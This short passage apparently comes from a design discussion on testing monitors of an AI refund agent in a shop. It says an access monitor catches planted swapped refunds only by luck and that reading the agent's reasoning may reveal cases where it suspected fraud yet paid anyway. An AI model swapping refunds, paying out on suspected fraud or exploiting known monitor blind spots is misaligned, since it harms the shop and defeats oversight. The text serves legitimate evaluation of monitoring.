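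The shop should report each kind of fault separately. The access monitor can detect swapped refunds only by luck, so the overall ranking would depend on how many of them the shop had planted. Reading the agent's reasoning might help little with swapped refunds, which already appear in the decisions, and more with cases where the agent suspected fraud but paid anyway. The shop could then use the review times to judge whether finding the extra faults was worth the time spent reading the longer records.
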